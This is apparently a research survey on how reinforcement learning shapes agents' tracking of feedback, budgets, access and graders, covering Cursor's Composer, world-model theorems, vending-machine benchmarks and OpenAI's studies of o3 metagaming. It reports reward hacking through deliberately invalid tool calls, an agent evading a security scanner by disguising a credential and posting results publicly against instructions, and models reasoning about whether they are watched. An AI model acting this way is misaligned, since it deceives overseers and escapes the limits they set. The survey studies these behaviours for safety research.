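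Meta ran a more controlled test on its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when a user would give a reply a heart, which users did for about one message in 1,000. They combined these predictions with rewards for helpfulness and safety, then randomly assigned users to versions of the chatbot trained with different weights on the predicted hearts. The version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts than the version that gave them no weight, but scored lower on helpfulness and safety.

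The most visible change the researchers saw in the replies was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Optimizing more strongly for hearts also produced repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The reward model received up to ten turns of the conversation, so it could have rewarded different replies for different people, but the changes the researchers describe are general and not specific to particular users.

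An advertisement's click rate averages over even more people. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used past Facebook campaigns in which advertisers had tried several texts with the same picture, title and target audience. They trained a reward model on pairs of these texts, counting the one with the higher click rate as better, and then used the model to train AdLlama, which suggests new versions of an advertiser's text.

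In a ten-week randomized trial in 2024, about 35,000 advertisers received suggestions either from AdLlama or from a model trained only to imitate selected advertisements. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. Advertisers using AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their text, although its reward did not depend on whether they would accept a suggestion.

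Everyone who saw an ad saw the same text, and the reward model scored that text without any information about who would read it. AdLlama could learn what wording suits a bookshop's customers, because the original text would mention the shop, but it could not learn to treat two of those customers differently. The trial measured clicks and advertisers' behavior, so it does not show whether the more effective ads were less accurate.

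### A coding agent and its users' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on reactions that are more specific to the moment. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

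$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%.

Suppose $p$ is 60% at half of all moments and 10% at the other half. A model that always makes suggestions earns 0.10 on average, while one that can tell the moments apart earns 0.175. The difference, 0.075, is the value of information. Jackson and his co-authors presume that the model learns some internal estimate of whether the programmer will accept, but they didn't look for one.

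Cursor's results suggest that the model became selective. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), while many rejected ones disappeared. Cutting suggestions at random would have reduced the number accepted too. Better suggestions may account for part of the change. The model was responding to what a programmer was likely to want at that point in the code, but Cursor doesn't report whether it treated two programmers differently in the same situation.

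In March 2026, Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described similar training for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a new checkpoint every five hours. In a randomized comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

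Composer also found two ways to avoid bad scores. The training software originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of edits was falling and changed the reward.

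Reward could have produced the first trick even if the agent didn't know how the software handled broken calls, though Cursor describes the trick as deliberate. On hard tasks, ordinary attempts tend to fail, so training makes them less likely. It never penalizes broken calls, so these become relatively more likely. On easy tasks, ordinary attempts succeed, so training reinforces them and broken calls become rarer. The agent would then break its tool calls mainly when it was likely to fail, and its behavior would look the same as that of an agent that understood the scoring.

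Cursor expects Composer to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. Users would then give feedback less often, but they would be judging a complete result instead of a single edit. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organizations. If one firm's programmers reward short explanations and another's reward thorough ones, training a separate version for each could store those preferences in the weights. A single version serving both would have to infer whose code it was editing.

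## 2025 to 2026: proofs of what a competent agent must keep track of

A coding agent that serves two firms that reward different styles of explanation can satisfy both only by working out whose code it is editing. Proving in general that success requires this kind of knowledge is harder. In a well-known early attempt from control theory, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

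A thermostat is the usual example of a regulator. It sets the heating, and the room's temperature depends on both the heating and the outside temperature, which varies. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), Conant and Ashby actually proved that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible always responds to the same situation in the same way. Conant and Ashby count this fixed pairing of situations with responses as a model.

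But the pairing can give every situation the same response. If a room is so well insulated that the lowest setting always keeps it at 20 degrees, the simplest perfect thermostat never changes its setting. It would count as a model of the weather even though it contains no information about the weather. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes John Wentworth, who wrote that the claim is "simply false" if a model means a reconstruction of the system's variables and structure. Like the thermostat, the agent described earlier always responds the same way, polishing every report because all its reviewers read only the summary.

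### What many-step goals reveal

Richens and colleagues avoid trivial models by requiring the agent to do well at many different goals, so one fixed response won't be enough. They also define a model more strictly, as an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole current state, and the next state depends only on that state and the action. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Its policy involves no randomness.

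A simple goal is to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine simple goals in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time. The proportional shortfall is the agent's *regret*. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can use them to estimate every one of these transition probabilities. If the true probability is $p$, the error is at most

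$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to offer the agent a choice that amounts to a bet. Suppose a supplier delivers on time 64% of the time, and we want to find this figure from the agent's behavior alone. We give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- press button A, then place ten orders, of which at most $k$ arrive on time;
- press button B, then place ten orders, of which more than $k$ arrive on time.

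The agent can't affect how many orders arrive on time, so its only decision is which button to press. When $k$ is 5, there is a 73% chance that more than five orders will be on time, so a perfect agent presses B. When $k$ is 6, there is a 51% chance that at most six will be, so it presses A. The switch at 6 gives an estimate of 6/10, or 60%. With 100 orders, the switch would come at 64, and the estimate would be exactly right.

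An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but the limit on its regret also limits its error. Each order adds two subgoals to the initial button press, so ten orders make a goal of depth 21. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the error at that depth is at most 16 percentage points. With 100 orders, a depth of 201, it is at most about 5 points. Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent at a depth of 201 has an error of at most about 7 points.

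Rare events are an exception. Suppose an auditor checks one order in 200. In 100 orders there is a 61% chance of no audit, so "at most $k$ audits" is the best bet for every $k$, including zero. A perfect agent would make the same choices if audits never happened. It would need to know about them only if its goals were longer or a single audit mattered more.

This comes close to proving that longer tasks require better models, but the goals in the proof are long only because they repeat one action and count the results. More repetitions help in the same way that a larger sample helps a survey. Running a business for a year is also a long task, but if the agent orders from a supplier only once, the task demands little precision about that supplier.

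The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. If the goal must come true at the next step, the best agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. It will choose the same supplier whether the two are reliable 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices needn't reveal any probability by considering an environment where every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from the choices. A short-sighted agent may still have a detailed model, for example from reading, but its success at immediate goals doesn't prove that it has one.

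Richens and colleagues tested their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from a record of 500 to 10,000 steps of random behavior and planned with its estimates. The method used only the agents' choices. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. Even so, with goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least data to 0.034 for those with the most. This suggests that the method can work when the theorem's assumptions fail. The agents learned without any reward, and their designers had built them to use a model, so the result is not evidence that reward produces models.

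### Hidden states and random choices

An agent can rarely see everything that matters about an overseer. It may see a reviewer's comments but not how strict the reviewer is. Language models also normally choose their actions with some randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and choose actions randomly, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that had to do only half as well as the best could choose its button by tossing a coin, and its choice would reveal nothing.

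Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive because it covers even environments where every state looks the same to the agent. He attributes this to the proof's goals, which have no deadline. After pressing the button, the agent can wander at random and will eventually reach every state it needs, so it only has to get the initial bet right. Cifuentes says penalizing delay might make the theorem false, which matters here because most real work has deadlines and costs.

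His other reservation is that the goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world at all. An agent rewarded for a reviewer's approval is closer to the second case. It needs to model what the reviewer privately thinks only as far as that affects the verdict.

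Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, changes the assumption about competence as well. He limits only the agent's average regret over some collection of tests, rather than requiring it to do well at every goal. This is more realistic, since an agent may do most of its work very well and fail at the rest, but it makes the result somewhat less precise. The error bound that Richens and colleagues proved shrinks towards zero as goals get deeper, while Nayebi's bound for fully observed environments stays above the average regret however deep the goals are.

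### The betting argument

For hidden states, Nayebi uses tests in which the agent bets on what will happen. The argument goes as follows.

1. A test consists of a fixed series of actions and an event that may follow, such as a manager granting a request. Given everything the agent has seen so far, the event has probability $p$. The agent bets for or against it, and then the actions run.
2. The better bet wins with probability $\frac12 + m$, where the margin $m = |p - \frac12|$ measures how far the event is from a coin toss. The worse bet wins with probability $\frac12 - m$.
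3. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability $w$, its chance of winning falls by $2mw$. Dividing this by the best possible chance gives its regret:

$$\delta = \frac{2mw}{\frac12 + m} = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

4. Low regret therefore means few wrong bets, unless the event is close to a coin toss. If $p$ is 0.9 and the regret is 5%, the agent bets wrongly less than 6% of the time. If $p$ is 0.52, it can bet wrongly 65% of the time with the same regret.
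5. The same holds on average over many tests and histories. An agent with low average regret must usually make the right bet wherever the margin is large, so it must have some way of telling the cases apart.

Suppose an agent is about to ask a manager for more computing time and must bet on whether the manager will agree. In half of the episodes, the agent used its last allowance carefully, and in the other half it overspent. The manager's latest message is the same in both cases, but the manager grants the request 90% of the time after careful use and 10% of the time after overspending.

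If the agent's memory merges the two histories, it must bet the same way after both. Let $q$ be its probability of betting that the manager will agree. It then wins with probability $0.9q + 0.1(1-q)$ after careful use and $0.1q + 0.9(1-q)$ after overspending. The average is

$$\tfrac12\,(0.1 + 0.8q) + \tfrac12\,(0.9 - 0.8q) = 0.5,$$

whatever $q$ is. If the agent keeps the histories apart, it bets on a yes after careful use and a no after overspending, and wins 90% of the time. The value of information about its past spending is therefore 0.4. In Nayebi's terms, merging the histories causes a regret of 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44%.

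Nayebi's theorem about memory generalizes this calculation. If only one test in ten concerns the computing time and the rest don't depend on its past use, an agent that merges the histories has an average regret of at least 4.4%, even if it does everything else perfectly. An agent with lower average regret must therefore keep the histories distinct in its memory. The argument holds for any form of memory, such as a pattern of activations or a line in the agent's notes.

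The threshold depends on how often each history occurs. If the agent had used its allowance carefully in nine episodes out of ten, it could always bet on a yes and win 82% of the time, compared with 90% for an agent that kept track. Nayebi rules out the extreme version of this by assuming that a confident yes is the right answer in a fair share of the tests, and a confident no in another fair share. Without that assumption, an agent that always gave the same answer could have very low regret, as the thermostat did in the well-insulated room.

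### How precise the agent's knowledge must be

For a bet of this kind, the agent only needs to know whether a probability is above or below 50%. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting may reveal no more than that. He constructs pairs of environments in which the same event has different probabilities, say 60% and 90%, but the best bet is the same on every test. An agent could bet perfectly in both without knowing which one it was in.

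The agent needs more precise knowledge when it has to compare the event with alternatives. In Nayebi's version, it chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the bet to a 60% lottery but not to a 70% one, its estimate of the event's probability must lie between the two. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 5 percentage points. With an average regret of 1%, the limit rises to 15 points.

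Ordinary work contains comparisons like these. Suppose the agent can either ask its manager for more computing time or use a slower method that works 70% of the time. To choose well, it needs to know whether the manager is more than 70% likely to agree. If it also has other options with different chances of success, it needs a more exact estimate of how likely the manager is to agree.

An agent that knows all these probabilities may still not know what would have happened if it had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose two arguments each persuade the manager half the time. The manager might have good days, when either would work, and bad days, when neither would. Or each argument might work on exactly the days when the other fails. An agent whose first argument failed could predict the manager very well and still not know whether the other would have worked. Nayebi uses a pair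 of environments with this structure to show that knowing the effects of every action doesn't settle such questions.

### Budgets and overseers

The regret formula also applies to the earlier example of two reviewers, one who runs tests and one who reads only the summary. An agent that cannot tell them apart does best by always producing sound work. This is the right choice with the tester, so the agent has no regret there. With the summary reader, it passes 70% of the time when it could pass 90%, a regret of about 22%. If the two reviewers are equally common, its average regret is about 11%, so any agent with lower average regret must be responding to some sign of who the reviewer is. If nine in ten reviewers read only the summary, that threshold falls to about 6%.

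The theorems therefore apply to budgets and overseers only when success depends on them in ways that vary from case to case. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. A developer could therefore limit what a task requires the agent to track by having every reviewer check work in the same way, although the agent might still have learned from text how reviewers differ.

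The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns agents that can pursue many goals, while a training task may have only one. A policy for a single goal that responds only to the current state is a list with one action for each state. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, that list can carry at most about 46 bits of information, while a full model has to describe 100 combinations of state and action. Developers now train language models on many kinds of task, which brings them closer to the theorem's conditions. But nobody has selected those tasks so that together they test every fact about the environment, as the goals in the proof do.

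The theorem doesn't cover some of the facts that matter most for oversight. It requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, so the environment can't include permanent bankruptcy or a permanent shutdown. Under Carlsmith's standard for strategic awareness, a system must understand what would follow if it tried to stop people from switching it off, and the theorem can't show that an agent must know this. The theorem also requires that probabilities never change, which excludes a manager who grows suspicious over time unless the state that the agent sees includes the manager's suspicion. Nayebi's theorem about memory is more flexible because the suspicion can be part of the hidden state and the agent doesn't need to be able to return from every state.

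Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem proves that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. The property the proofs establish is closest to conditioning, meaning that the agent changes its actions when the facts change. The proofs don't show what the agent values or that it reasons about its overseer.

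These proofs also don't show where an agent's knowledge came from. Richens and colleagues prove their result for any sufficiently competent agent, regardless of how its developers trained or built it. Wentworth calls results of this kind selection theorems, and *Selection theorems* explains that such a theorem may describe only what the best agents have in common, and not the process that produces them. For example, an agent could have learned from text that managers are less generous to people who overspend, and then needed no reward to bet correctly.

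Nayebi proves that, under certain conditions, two agents whose regret approaches zero on the same tests must divide histories in the same way. The main condition is that neither agent's memory contains distinctions the tests don't require. If one such agent had learned about managers by reading and the other by trial and error, their memories would sort histories into the same groups, so the groups would not reveal how each agent had learned.

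The theorems can still help researchers who compare checkpoints from before and after RL. Suppose a model wins half of its bets about computing time before RL and 85% afterwards. A model that merged the two histories could win only half, so the later checkpoint must be distinguishing them. The earlier checkpoint's score doesn't show whether it merged the histories or retained the information about overspending but failed to use it when placing its bets.

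## 2025 to 2026: budgets, time and access in agents given long tasks

Few researchers have compared checkpoints in this way to study how models track resources. Most of the evidence comes from tests of finished models, which can show that an agent keeps track of its money or time, but not how it learned to. A model that orders less stock when cash is short might have learned this from text about small businesses, from example conversations or from RL. To show that RL caused the behavior, researchers have to compare the same model before and after RL, or copies that differ only in the reward.

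### Early comparisons

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tests agents in 134 text-based choose-your-own-adventure games. GPT-4 labeled the scenes for, among other things, whether the player gained economic, social or physical power. The researchers added up the labels over a game and compared each agent's total with that of a player who chose at random. Agents trained by RL to collect the games' points gained more power and did more harm than the random player.

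A random player is a rough stand-in for an untrained agent, so comparing the trained agents with one is close to comparing them before and after training. But the games' writers decided what earned points, and players often win by getting rich or being promoted. The agents learned to gain power where it earned points, which they could do without recognizing it as power.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is named after a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over everything that could help. He, Li and colleagues gave language models goals such as making money, and another language model judged whether the responses pursued aims, such as self-replication, that would help with many goals. Models trained directly by RL, such as OpenAI's o1, did this more often than models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-4o.

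That difference is hard to attribute to RL. The models also differed in their training data and in how much they reasoned before answering. Training on human feedback usually involves RL too, with a different source of reward. The scenarios were short, so the study provides little evidence about long tasks.

### Running a vending machine

Andon Labs' vending machine tests track an agent's money over much longer runs. In the original version, agents started with $500. A run could last 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens, but it ended early if the agent couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, which counted cash and unsold stock. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person try the task for five hours.

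| Player | Average final net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one attempt) | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Every model eventually stopped selling in at least some runs. The failures did not tend to begin when the model's working memory filled up, so Backlund and Petersson doubt that memory limits caused them. More often, an agent lost track of where its goods were. Even in its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered new products when the machine ran low instead of restocking from its own storage, so more and more of its money was tied up in unsold stock. It could look up what was in storage, but it did not base its orders on that information. In the run where it announced that it was closing the business, it then noticed that it was still being charged the $2 fee and tried to contact the FBI.

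Later versions are harder. Epoch AI reports each model's average over five runs of Vending-Bench 2, the year-long test. In another version, several agents run competing machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about a fifth of that in the original test, which had a different length and different rules, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

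According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company also had seven real machines in offices by that month. AI agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, and could pay Andon Labs to do the physical work.

Other researchers have since built similar tests around online shops and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026), which extends the idea to vending machines at several sites, notes that it is hard to tell from final results alone why an agent succeeded or failed. Some of the newer tests therefore score separate parts of the work or trace gains and losses to particular actions, which helps show whether an agent made money by watching its stock or by luck.

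Even with detailed scoring, these tests measure a model's performance without showing which part of its training produced it. Claude Opus 5 may run a shop better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet because of better pretraining, more RL or both. A company could measure the effect of RL by running the test on checkpoints from before and after it, with the same tools and instructions.

### Knowing how much is left

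An agent can manage a budget well only if it knows roughly how much of it the rest of the task will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this knowledge separately from success at the task. They recorded a model working on a task with no limit, then replayed the attempt to the same model one turn at a time. At each turn, they asked it to estimate a range for how much more it would use, or to say that it could no longer finish within the budget.

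The study tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that require searching, repairs to real software, and a simulated warehouse. The first three settings limited tokens or turns. In the warehouse, the agent bought and allocated stock for 24 weeks under limits on money, time and storage space.

In all twenty combinations of model and setting, the model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated. On attempts that ended in failure, models that had used 60% of the budget still said more than 70% of the time that they could finish. They usually recognized the failure only in the last fifth. Models that succeeded more often were only slightly better at these estimates (correlation of about 0.35).

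In the warehouse task, Lin and colleagues compared the models' estimates with a simple calculation that assumes spending will continue at the same average rate. The models usually did better than the calculation for storage space but often no better for money, so a good estimate of money may reflect simple arithmetic and little understanding of the business.

One possible reason these models were so optimistic, even after a lot of training, is that ordinary outcome rewards do not punish wasted effort. If failure earns 0 whether it comes early or late, an agent can only gain by continuing, however small its chance of success, so it does not need an accurate estimate of that chance to decide when to stop. The estimate is very useful to users, who pay for the tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping whenever the model judged the task impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens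 spent on failed attempts and lower the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Lin and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make such estimates. Supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy at predicting whether it could finish from 25.5% to about 90%. They conclude that the ability was already latent in the model. The low starting accuracy supports this. Random guessing between two answers would be right about 50% of the time, so a model that scores well below that probably has a strong bias towards one answer, and correcting a bias takes less training than learning to predict costs.

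Estimating the remaining cost was harder. After both fine-tuning and RL, the true cost fell within the model's predicted range at most 47% of the time. When the researchers used RL without fine-tuning first, training collapsed. As in the experiment with invented chatbots and German film reviews, RL worked after training on text had made the right behavior likely enough to reinforce.

This experiment rewarded the model directly for its estimates, so it shows that a developer can train a model to report its budget, but not that a model rewarded only for finishing tasks would learn to track that budget.

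### Training under a limit

The most direct causal evidence comes from Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that an agent operates by writing code. Each task had a randomly chosen budget that limited the agent's turns, tokens or calls to the apps. They trained a separate agent for each resource. Every turn, the agent read its total budget and how much remained.

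They compared ten rewards that depended on the budget with one that did not. For the latter, the agent earned 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, even if it overspent. The simplest budget-dependent reward, which they call Gate, was

$$\tilde{R} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent completes the task and } C \le B,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $C$ is what the agent spent and $B$ is its budget. Because all the agents read the same information about their budgets, differences between them must come from the reward, apart from chance and some differences in how the rewards handled the end of an attempt.

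Under the first reward, the stated budget has no value of information because the agent's reward doesn't depend on it. Consistent with this, agents trained on task success alone spent more on harder tasks, but about the same whether the stated budget was large or small. Agents trained with budget-dependent rewards generally used more turns and tokens when they had larger budgets, but their use of app calls depended mostly on how hard the task was and changed little with the budget.

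The 9-billion-parameter agents trained with Gate and two other budget-dependent rewards also made more app calls per turn when they had a smaller budget. They made about 1.9 calls per turn with a budget of 10 turns, and 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. Making several calls in one turn saves turns, and the instructions advised all the agents to do this.

With a budget of 15 turns, the model averaged 1.45 calls per turn before training and 1.03 after training on task success alone. Outcome reward seems to have removed a useful habit of saving turns, perhaps because doing one thing at a time is safer when extra turns aren't penalized. The averages include only attempts that stayed within budget, so part of the drop could come from a change in which attempts did so.

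Without extra training, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 turns, and the smaller one 19%. Training on task success alone raised these rates, and the better budget-dependent rewards raised them further. The gains carried over to budgets that the agents had not seen in training. With limits on turns, they also carried over to harder tasks with unfamiliar apps, and to ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks that uses the same kind of code. The agents must therefore have learned a general way to adjust their behavior to the budget figure they read, rather than just being equally sparing every time.

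### The price of overspending

The exact form of the reward affected what the agents learned. One reward subtracted a penalty that grew from zero with the amount of overspending, so an agent that completed a task while spending 20% too much still earned 0.9. Lamb and colleagues compared each method's rate of success within budget with that of the best method at the same budget. The reward with the gradual penalty trailed the best method by 14 percentage points on average, and Gate trailed it by 3.3. Although the written limit was the same, agents seem to have treated it about as strictly as the reward enforced it.

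Another reward, Gate-Neg, gave −1 for any overspending. Suppose an agent is almost out of turns and has a 30% chance of finishing in time if it continues. Otherwise, it will overspend. Stopping earns 0 under either reward. Under Gate, continuing earns 0.3 on average, so the agent should continue. Under Gate-Neg, it earns

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-1) = -0.4,$$

so the agent should stop. In general, continuing is worthwhile under Gate-Neg only if the chance of finishing in time is above 50%. This makes an estimate of that chance worth having, which it was not under Gate, at least for this decision. Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally stayed within budget most often, but fell 6 percentage points short of the best method on success. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty made them hesitant near the limit.

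Letting agents exceed their budget during training also helped. When the software stopped each attempt at the limit, agents fell 7.6 percentage points short of the best method, more than twice the shortfall with Gate. Attempts that run past the limit and get no reward can teach an agent which actions to avoid, but if the software cuts them off, training never includes the actions after the limit.

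Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, found similar benefits for agents that answer questions by searching. They first trained an agent with a gradually shrinking search budget, reminding it how many searches remained and prompting it on how to spread them out. They then removed the reminders and prompts and continued training under varying budgets. The reward combined correctness with search efficiency, and gave efficiency more weight on questions the agent usually got right. The agent outperformed other methods at every budget, including budgets outside its training range.

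Good budgeting can also come from software outside the model. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds planning software to an existing agent without retraining it. The software uses a second model to simulate what a paid tool might return, and estimates future costs before the agent commits to a call. Someone who saw only the agent's spending could easily attribute the planner's effect to RL.

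### Where the evidence on resources is thin

Lamb and colleagues' comparison is the cleanest of these, but it has several limits. Most of its results come from one training run per method, on two sizes of one family of models. The researchers kept the advice in the instructions throughout, so they can't separate its effect from the reward's. The "untrained" models had already been through ordinary post-training, which may have included rewards for saving tokens or calls. The tasks took tens of turns, whereas running a simulated business for a year takes thousands of messages.

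The experiment also did not involve money, which Lamb and colleagues leave for future work. More importantly, the agents couldn't increase their budgets. In the terms of the causal diagrams, they had a reason to respond to the original budget but no way to influence it. Their success generally rose with the number of turns they used, so an agent that could have asked for more turns would often have had a reason to. The study shows that reward can teach an agent to stay within a budget, but it does not test whether reward teaches agents to seek a larger one.

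There is much less causal evidence about how RL affects models' reasoning about resources than about how it affects their reasoning about graders. In 2025 and 2026, researchers followed large models through RL and measured how their reasoning about graders changed. Controlled experiments on resources have used small models, mostly with explicit limits on computation. In an equivalent study of money, researchers would train copies of one model to run a business, rewarding some for profit and others for something that doesn't depend on cash. They would then give both groups a new business with a different cash balance. They could also offer loans, to see whether the copies rewarded for profit had learned when more money would help.

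### Access and persistence

Access is also a resource. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's own use of a model trained to work for long periods without help. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction on their access. This model often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it.

In one case, the user told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a gap in the restrictions, then posted the results publicly. In another case, it disguised a login credential and wrote that it did so to get past a security scanner.

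The second case is stronger evidence that the model was tracking its access. An agent can get past a restriction by persistence alone, without understanding it. If each attempt has a 2% chance of finding a gap, an agent that tries 50 times will succeed about 64% of the time. The model that disguised the credential, however, had identified what was blocking it and changed its actions accordingly.

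OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless separately can together do something nobody would approve. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a run went on. Training them to remember better helped them follow their instructions for longer. Some of the unwanted behavior may therefore have occurred because the model lost track of a limit, much as the vending machine agents lost track of their stock.

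The account does not show that rewards on long tasks caused the persistence. OpenAI compared a new model with earlier ones that probably differed in many other ways, and a more capable model will find more gaps even if it is no more likely to look for them. Separating these explanations would require training two copies of the same model, one on short tasks and one on long tasks, then testing both under the same restrictions for the same number of attempts.

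### How long the tasks are now

Agents can now do much longer tasks than they could when Cotra and Carlsmith wrote about them. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

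The individual time horizon estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few tasks that long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

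Horizons also look shorter in companies' everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures for real work inside two AI companies, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Tests with clear goals and checkable answers may therefore be a poor guide to how long an agent can manage a messy project.

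A time horizon measures how long a person would need for a test task, not how long a model's training episodes were. A model could learn to do day-long tasks from much shorter ones, much as the models trained on chains of mathematics problems learned longer tasks from shorter ones on a small scale. It is still unknown whether training on longer tasks makes agents seek resources. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) suggests that RL on long tasks may push models towards resource-seeking, manipulation and rule-breaking, and reports that the group was then studying whether misalignment increases with such training.

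## 2025 to 2026: how training changed models' reasoning about their graders

Researchers have tracked how reasoning about graders changes during RL most closely in OpenAI's o3, a model released in April 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of the RL that made o3 more capable, before any safety training. They gave checkpoints from this run a set of alignment tests, which are scenarios that tempt a model to lie, cheat or underperform on purpose. The share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on any such tests.

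Schoen and Nitishinskaya call the broader pattern *metagaming*, after tabletop players who choose a move using knowledge from outside the game. The term covers any reasoning about scoring or oversight that goes beyond the scenario described in the task. In one test, the model was told not to run code, and it reasoned about whether anyone would see if it did. In another, it was asked to fix software that could not be fixed, and it reasoned about hidden tests that might run after it submitted its work. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or working for a real user, and it can be wrong about what earns reward.

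A monitor that read the model's reasoning found that metagaming also increased on hard engineering tasks, where the model never mentioned alignment tests at any point in the run.

### Longer reasoning, and a reversed incentive

Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked whether metagaming rose only because the model's reasoning got longer, since a model that writes more will mention everything more often. In a test where the model records values above a permitted limit and comes under pressure to falsify the log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

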